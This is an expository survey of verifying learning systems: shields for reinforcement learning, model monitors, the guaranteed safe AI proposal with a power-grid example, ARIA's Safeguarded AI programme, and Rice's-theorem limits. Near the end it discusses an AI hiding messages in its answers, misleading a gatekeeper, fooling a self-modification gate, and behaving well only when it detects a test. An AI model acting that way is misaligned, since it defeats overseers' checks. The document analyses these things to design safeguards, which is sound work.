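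A verifier can also keep the old case splits and recompute only the bounds. In the example, splitting at x = 0 still works after the first two updates. In 2023 Shubham Ugare and others applied this idea to slightly altered networks and reported average speed-ups of 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. Speed-ups of this size help with occasional updates but are far too small for 80 updates a second.

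The remaining option is a theorem that holds whatever the weights become. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, used an automatic solver to prove such properties for a model of a controller like the F-15's. For one axis of rotation, let e be the tracking error, s the error accumulated over time, and d the difference between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage. The model is

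rate of change of e = −p·e − q·s + d

rate of change of s = e

where p and q are positive constants of the conventional controller. A short version of the argument uses the Lyapunov-like function V = e² + q·s². Its rate of change is

2e(−p·e − q·s + d) + 2q·s·e = −2p·e² + 2e·d

The terms with s cancel, and V falls whenever |e| is greater than |d|/p. Since V cannot fall forever, the error must keep returning to a band whose width depends on d.

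This argument does not involve the weights, so it holds however they are updated. But it assumes that the network's correction stays close to the effect of the damage, which is what the learning is supposed to achieve. The error may also leave the band between returns. Tiwari then included the learning rule and proved that the combined system is stable, but only if the damage and the network's inputs stay constant. Tiwari calls the assumption of constant inputs strong, and in flight those inputs change whenever the aircraft moves.

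The analysis also revealed a weakness in a related design that estimates the damaged aircraft's characteristics directly. The design's standard estimation method needs varied data. Flying straight and level, for example, provides little information about how the aircraft now rolls. In an unfavourable case that Tiwari constructed, the estimate was still 10% off after 10,000 updates, and the simulated flight controller was close to such a case.

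### A shield on eight squares

Engineers can also verify a simpler component around the learner instead of the learner itself. This component, called a shield, checks a learned controller's actions as it runs and replaces any that could break a safety rule. The floating limiter did a similar job without a proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) set out the method for reinforcement learning. The shield has to work during training as well as afterwards, because a controller learning by trial and error can wreck the machine.

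Consider a robot on this grid:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | floor | floor | goal |
| **2** | start | ice | ice | pit |

The robot can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. On ice, whatever it tries, it may slide one square to the right instead. The shield takes four steps to build and use:

1. Write the safety rule: the robot must never be in the pit, d2.
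2. Write a model of the possible moves, including every slide.
3. Find the squares from which the robot can stay safe forever. First remove d2. Then remove c2, because any action there may end in the pit. Then remove b2, because any action there may end in c2. The start square survives, since the robot can go up or stay, and so do the four squares in the top row.
4. During operation, allow only actions whose every possible result is one of these five squares.

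The shield therefore blocks "right" at the start, although the pit is three squares away and the robot might well cross the first patch of ice unharmed. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. They treat the calculation as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can let the learner choose and correct only unsafe choices. Either way, a robot on a safe square moves to another safe square, so it never reaches the pit. This argument doesn't depend on the learner, so it holds for a network of any size, however training changes its weights. For systems with continuous motion, a barrier function can mark out the safe region in a similar way.

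The model also has to include only what matters for the safety rule, so it can leave out the robot's camera, its battery and the reward for reaching the goal. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a very abstract model can therefore be enough for a complex system. However, safety alone doesn't get the robot to its goal. A robot that never leaves the start square satisfies the rule, and the shield does nothing to make it move.

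### Accepting some risk

Strict shields can forbid too much, so some shields allow actions with a small probability of disaster. Suppose the robot slides on 10% of its moves on ice. From b2 it can try to go up, and it would fall into the pit only if it slid twice in a row, which has a probability of 1%. A shield with a threshold of 5% would let the robot enter b2 but would not let it choose to enter c2, where the risk is 10%.

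The threshold limits the risk of each decision, but the risk accumulates over many decisions. A learner that enters b2 a hundred times during training has at least a 63% chance of falling into the pit, even though the shield allowed every step. To limit the total risk, a designer has to set a risk budget for the whole run.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields of this kind on two grid worlds. In one, the learner has to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without touching lava. In the other, it has to avoid being caught by an adversary. The experiments compare training under shields with different thresholds to training without a shield, and average the results over five runs each. In the second world, the shield assumed the worst about the adversary's moves, so the learner could concentrate on the task instead of having to learn to avoid capture by being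 caught. This suggests that a shield doesn't have to reduce performance, and can even speed up learning when most early failures would have been safety violations.

The software writes the shield's model from the description of the game, and the user never has to read it. This makes shields much easier to use, but it also means that the model matches the world by construction. The experiments therefore show what a shield can do with a correct model, but don't test it in unfamiliar surroundings.

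### When the model is wrong

Suppose the floor at c1 turns out to be slippery too, and the robot sometimes slips down to c2. The shield was built without this move, so it lets the robot enter c1, and after a slip no action is safe. If the designers add the move to the model, the shield becomes correct again, but c1 is no longer safe. Since the robot can reach the goal only through c1 or the pit, the corrected shield prevents it from ever reaching the goal.

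Sensor errors can cause the same kind of failure. If the robot is at b1 but its position sensor reads a1, the shield permits "down", which is safe at a1 but takes the robot onto the ice from b1.

In 2018 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer proposed justified speculative control, which checks the model while the system runs. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its two monitors. The controller monitor allows only actions proven safe under the model, and the model monitor checks whether what happens is consistent with the model.

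Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D. Every T seconds, it may accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. Accelerating is safe if the car could still stop afterwards:

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ D

At v = 10 metres per second, with T = 1, A = 2 and B = 5, the left-hand side is 11 + 14.4 = 25.4 metres. The controller monitor therefore permits acceleration if the obstacle is at least 25.4 metres away. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the learner can choose any permitted action, and the proof guarantees that the car will not hit the obstacle.

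If the model monitor finds a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try "speculative" actions outside the proved set. These are justified in the sense that the proved actions have lost their guarantee too, but nothing guarantees that they will work. One variant rewards the learner for getting back to conditions that the model describes.

The warning may also come too late. Suppose the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It can still accelerate at that rate, so nothing looks wrong as it speeds up from 10 to 12 metres per second, starting 25.4 metres from the obstacle. One second later, it has 14.4 metres left and starts to brake. The model monitor now detects the ice, but the car needs 36 metres to stop. If it had braked at the beginning, it would have stopped in 25 metres, just avoiding the crash. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar images,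 the model monitor looks for wrong predictions, and some model errors produce none until the car relies on the part of the model that is wrong.

Fulton and Platzer's follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), offers one remedy, which is to consider several models at once. In the example, the car would accelerate only if that is safe on both dry and icy roads, which requires 47 metres. Once braking has shown that the road is dry, the car can drop the icy model and use the shorter distance. This works if one of the models is correct and stays correct, but it would fail if there were a patch of ice further along the same road.

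Another remedy is to leave the uncertain quantity as a symbol in the proof. The formula above is valid for any braking rate B, so the car can start with a cautious value and raise it as measurements come in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) develops shields of this type. If the data support a braking rate of at least 4, the required distance is 29 metres. The guarantee is then statistical, because an estimate from data can be wrong. It also covers only the quantities that the designers left open, so a formula with an unknown braking rate does not account for a steering fault.

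Shielding is harder still without a model from the designers. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state much as the grid example does, but the model has to come from the learner's own experience. Such a model cannot reliably include a danger that the learner has never met, so some accidents have to happen before the shield can prevent others like them. In 2024 Daniel Bethell and others tested a shield that learns from experience which actions are dangerous. It cut safety violations during training by about half compared with other methods and earned similar rewards. This is an improvement, but still far from the zero violations that a shield guarantees when its model is correct.

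Cameras make the dependence on sensors harder to manage, because the braking formula needs the distance to the obstacle and a camera supplies only pixels. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* uses an object detector to find the objects in each image and applies proved safety rules to their positions. The learner avoided all unsafe behaviour in the benchmark tasks. On a real road, however, the rules protect only against obstacles that the detector finds, and no proof covers how well it finds them in snow.

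## Guaranteed safe AI: a proposal to verify general systems, and its limits

A shield for a robot on eight squares needs only a list of possible moves and a one-line safety rule. In 2024, David Dalrymple and others proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that would put far more capable AI systems behind a checker that works on a similar principle. Nora Ammann, a co-author, summarises the approach and answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

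Under this proposal, the AI does not act on the world directly. It suggests a schedule, a design or a control program, and a gatekeeper lets the suggestion through only with a proof that it is safe enough. The proof needs three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if someone carried out the suggestion.
- A safety specification states, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable.
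- A verifier checks that the suggestion meets the specification according to the model, for example by proving an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Let π be the suggestion and W the set of ways the world might behave according to the model. The verifier then proves

P_w(harm, given π) ≤ ε for every w in W

The real probability of harm is also at most ε if the real world behaves like some w in W and "harm" in the specification covers everything people would want to prevent. The proof establishes neither condition, and most of the dispute about the proposal concerns them.

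Under this proposal, the AI's own network can remain a black box. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that nobody can reason about the weights of large models. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees concern the world model and do not require anyone to analyse those weights.

A "guaranteed" system can also have a nonzero failure rate. Ammann distinguishes a yes-or-no proof from a proved limit on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating. A weaker kind of proof shows only that a calculation would reach a correct limit if it ran for long enough.

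### Balancing a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme based on the proposal, lists power grids among the applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A simplified grid with invented numbers is enough to explain the argument.

Supply and demand on a grid have to stay nearly equal, and a large mismatch can cause a blackout. Suppose an AI sets the output of ten gas generators for the next half hour, and a battery covers any difference of up to 120 megawatts (MW) in either direction. The world model consists of three statements:

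- Demand will be between 950 and 1,050 MW.
- Wind power will be between 100 and 200 MW.
- Each generator has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing.

The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout per half hour.

The AI suggests 850 MW of gas power, or 85 MW per generator. If no generator fails, the largest possible shortfall is 1,050 − 100 − 850 = 100 MW. The largest surplus is also 100 MW, so the battery can handle either. This part of the proof holds for any demand and wind within the ranges, however likely each value is.

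But if one generator fails, the shortfall may reach 185 MW. The chance that at least one of the ten fails is at most 10/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. The gatekeeper rejects the plan because this upper bound is a hundred times the allowed risk.

The AI then reserves 190 MW of battery power, so that a blackout requires at least two failures. If failures are independent, both generators in any given pair fail with a probability of at most 1 in 10 billion. The total across all 45 pairs is at most 4.5 in a billion, so the new plan passes.

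But generators that share a gas pipeline may fail together. If the model allows any connection between failures, the worst case is that generators always fail in pairs. There would then be half as many double failures as there were single failures in the first calculation, so the limit can be no lower than 1 in 20,000.

| Battery | Assumption about failures | Proved limit per half hour | Expected blackouts per year at that limit |
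|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | None | 1 in 10,000 | 1.75 |
| 190 MW | Independent | 4.5 in a billion | 0.00008 |
| 190 MW | None | 1 in 20,000 | 0.88 |

Engineers who know about the pipeline can get a lower limit than the one in the last row. If they can show that the pipeline fails at most once in 10 million half hours, and that failures are otherwise independent, the limit is just over 1 in 10 million and the plan passes again.

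### The model and the world

Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann answers, argues that such proofs describe a simplified model and cannot guarantee anything about the world. Dickson points out that engineers proved the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the lander would land.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model allows everything the real world might do, and possibly more. For example, the statement "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Complete data about the starting conditions are unnecessary for the same reason.

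This answers the claim that only a perfect model would do. In the grid example, however, allowing for any connection between failures makes the model safer to rely on but weakens the proved limit more than 10,000-fold. The proposal therefore works best where people know enough to exclude most possibilities. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Ammann's own example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot whose simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, but there is no proved limit on the simulation's error.

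Biology is a harder test. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a narrower check: compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious rule. But it covers only infection, so it would miss a gene for a toxin. It also requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact. Hatfield-Dodds compares the requirements of such proposals to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown.

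Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, avoids having to model the biology. In his version, a safety board lists the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof shows only that a synthesis machine cannot make any others. Designers can model such a machine much better than they can model a human body, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe.

Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a backup when observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring checks this. But the warning may come too late, as with the icy road in the previous section.

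### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect model, the operator must still decide what to forbid. Suppose the grid AI may also disconnect customers. A rule that supply must match demand would allow it to cut off a hospital to reduce demand. The operator can add an exception for hospitals, then one for people with medical equipment at home, but cannot prove that the list is complete. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects more generally that proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty, which is impossible.

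Ammann answers that a specification does not have to capture everything people value. It can list the states a particular system must avoid, separately from what the system should achieve. Anyone can inspect such a list, whereas it is hard to tell how written principles used in training affect a language model's behaviour. Other AI systems can search for plans that satisfy the rules but look wrong, such as the one that disconnects the hospital, though failing to find more would not show that none exist.

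The programme's 2026 thesis suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway. But "doing nothing" needs a definition too. If it means leaving the generators at their night-time output while morning demand rises by 300 MW, a blackout is almost certain, so even a reckless plan would look no worse. If it means doing what a human operator would have done, the model has to predict the operator's actions.

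People also have to agree on ε, because a lower risk of blackouts requires more reserve power, which costs more. Ammann includes research on this among the programme's aims, for example on how affected groups can discuss acceptable risks and combine their differing preferences.

A very capable AI might also harm people through its answers, by hiding messages in them or manipulating whoever reads them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. In the first grid plan, with 120 MW of battery power, any gas output from 830 to 870 MW keeps the grid balanced if no generator fails. Choosing among these 41 whole numbers could convey more than five bits each half hour, or 257 bits over the 48 half hours of a day. Requiring the AI to pick the lowest permitted output, 830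 MW, cuts the daily total to 48 bits. One commenter points out that the time the AI takes to answer could also convey information.

Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for this approach and does not recommend it for chatbots. It suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that people understand scientifically and are not chaotic. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite such areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The complaint has some merit, because a gatekeeper on the grid does not restrain an AI that someone runs elsewhere without one. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications could add up, and that securing power, water and computer networks would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do.

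### The size of the proofs

The grid proof takes a few lines, but a proof about thousands of generators and power lines could be enormous. Omohundro would require the AI to supply a proof with each solution, so that the gatekeeper only has to check it.

The machine-written software proofs of 2026 suggest that proof length is no longer the main obstacle, but physical systems remain difficult for other reasons. Ammann acknowledges that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes to use learned certificates such as Lyapunov functions instead.

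Designers can also shorten the period that a proof covers. In one arrangement that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that the AI's next two steps leave the system in a state from which a conventional backup controller can recover. If the check fails, the backup takes over. This approach requires knowing which states the backup can recover from.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but much less with modelling and specification, where most of the difficulty lies. If those tasks required superintelligence, the help would come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models for human experts to check. Software projects from 2026 offer some support for this, since one AI agent wrote the specifications for the Signal library under human guidance. But software is far easier to model than a grid or a cell.

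Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the particular machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, and acknowledges that the hardware would itself have to be trustworthy.

### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme called Safeguarded AI around the proposal, with Dalrymple as its director. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

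ARIA planned to spend £18 million on adapting machine-learning systems to this way of working. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled that part just before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would get funding.

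The £18 million went to tools instead. ARIA is funding a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physical motion and chance, a database in which many AI agents can store and check proofs at once, and ways for people to review specifications. Ammann adds that the programme also changed direction because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so it turned to making society more resilient. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

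The 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet. Dalrymple argued that results come faster in information technology than elsewhere, and that AI is putting sophisticated cyberattacks within reach of more people. There was also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which systems with verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including one on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

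Choosing a firewall also avoids much of what the critics object to, because it runs on a processor with a precise manual and its specification concerns data packets. However, a firewall protects infrastructure from attackers, whereas the original gatekeeper was meant to control a powerful AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027. One open question Ammann lists is how far the programme can rely on AI agents that may not be fully aligned or reliable.

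### Rice's theorem

A perfect model and a perfect specification would still not make it possible to build a verifier that works for every program. The mathematician Henry Rice proved this in 1953. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies the same reasoning to a gatekeeper that must decide whether a program will ever "open the safe", meaning perform some forbidden action. The proof is by contradiction:

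1. Suppose a checker always gives the right answer to this question, for every program.
2. Take any program M and input w, and write a new program: "Run M on w. When it finishes, open the safe."
3. The new program opens the safe exactly when M finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any given program ever finishes.
4. Turing showed that no checker can do this. If one could, someone could write a program that asks the checker whether that same program will finish and then does the opposite.

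Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property. We then choose a program q that lacks it and replace "open the safe" in step 2 with "behave like q". The new program lacks the property exactly when M finishes. If the program that does nothing lacks the property, the same argument works with a q that has it.

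The theorem applies even to simple programs. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample and opens the safe if it finds one. To certify this program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle also examines which facts a gatekeeper can confirm from evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. If the rule is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, no method can confirm every violation either, because when one copy of the output stops short, the program may have leaked the secret or may just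 be slow.

If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. This always gives the right answer but may take too long, and Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to be hard to check. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but much less so for an AI that might try to mislead its gatekeeper.

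### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. Suppose a program is harmless today but will replace itself tomorrow with the program from step 2. Even if today's version is proven safe, its replacement is safe only if M never finishes. Therefore, no general procedure can determine from a system's present safety whether its next version will be safe.

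A gate that approves or rejects each modification has the same problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs a candidate modification that consults the gate about itself, then behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is wrong. Wrongly rejecting the candidate is less serious because it only loses a useful modification. A gate can therefore be safe if it sometimes rejects good changes.

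*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines how many modifications a gate has to reject. If the gate is a statistical classifier that wrongly accepts a small share of dangerous modifications, the risk accumulates, so the classifier has to become stricter over time to keep the total risk limited. The paper proves that, for a broad range of tightening schedules, the classifier eventually accepts so few good modifications that improvement stops. A gate that requires proofs does not have to become stricter, because it accepts nothing that violates its specification. The number of good modifications it accepts can keep growing in proportion to the number of candidates.

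Proof-based gates are also limited because an AI that reasons in a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot fully certify a successor that relies on the same system. This limit is related to the obstacle that Russell and colleagues noted in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this limit and Rice's theorem restrict self-improvement but do not rule it out, and proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

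### Why proofs about particular systems remain possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Klein and colleagues proved the seL4 kernel correct, although no general method could have decided the question for all kernels. For trained ReLU networks, a general method does exist. Checking every on-off pattern of the units eventually finishes and settles any property that linear conditions can express. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of a single finite system is decidable in principle, though sometimes intractable.

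Designers can also restrict themselves to systems that are easy to verify. A program that contains no instruction for opening the safe, and has no means of adding one, will not open it, whatever puzzles it tries to solve. Omohundro relies on this point when he argues that engineers choose what to build, so they need proofs only for their own designs. A gatekeeper can refuse everything else. According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it can decide either way on the rest.

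Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless concludes that a system cannot be both truly general and permanently verifiable as safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats shields and proof-carrying code (programs that come with their own safety proofs) as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness. They do require such sacrifices, but the conclusion is too strong if it means that the learning part has to stop changing. Just as the seL4 proof covers user programs written later, the gatekeeper could let the grid AI retrain itself every night and still block any schedule that lacked a valid proof. Only the gatekeeper and its model have to stay fixed, or change under separate checks.

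### Evidence from behaviour

Where nobody can supply a proof, developers usually rely on tests of behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests can reveal violations but cannot by themselves establish that a model is aligned. Suppose model A always follows its rules, while model B follows them only when it detects a test. If B detects every test, the two models give the same answers throughout. By Bayes' rule,

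odds of A against B after the tests = odds before × P(results if A) / P(results if B)

Both probabilities are the same, so the odds do not change, however many tests the developers run.

The argument works only if B can tell tests from real use. If the developers instead check a random sample of real requests afterwards, B cannot tell which requests will be checked, and the sampling limits from the previous sections apply. Even a long record without failures would not rule out a model that behaves well until a particular date or a rare signal.

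A gatekeeper does not have to distinguish model A from model B, because it checks each suggestion regardless of why the model made it. A grid schedule that passes the check has the same proved limit on blackouts whichever model wrote it. Nobody knows how to write a check for a request such as "advise me on whether to sell my house", so the user still has to decide whether to trust the model.
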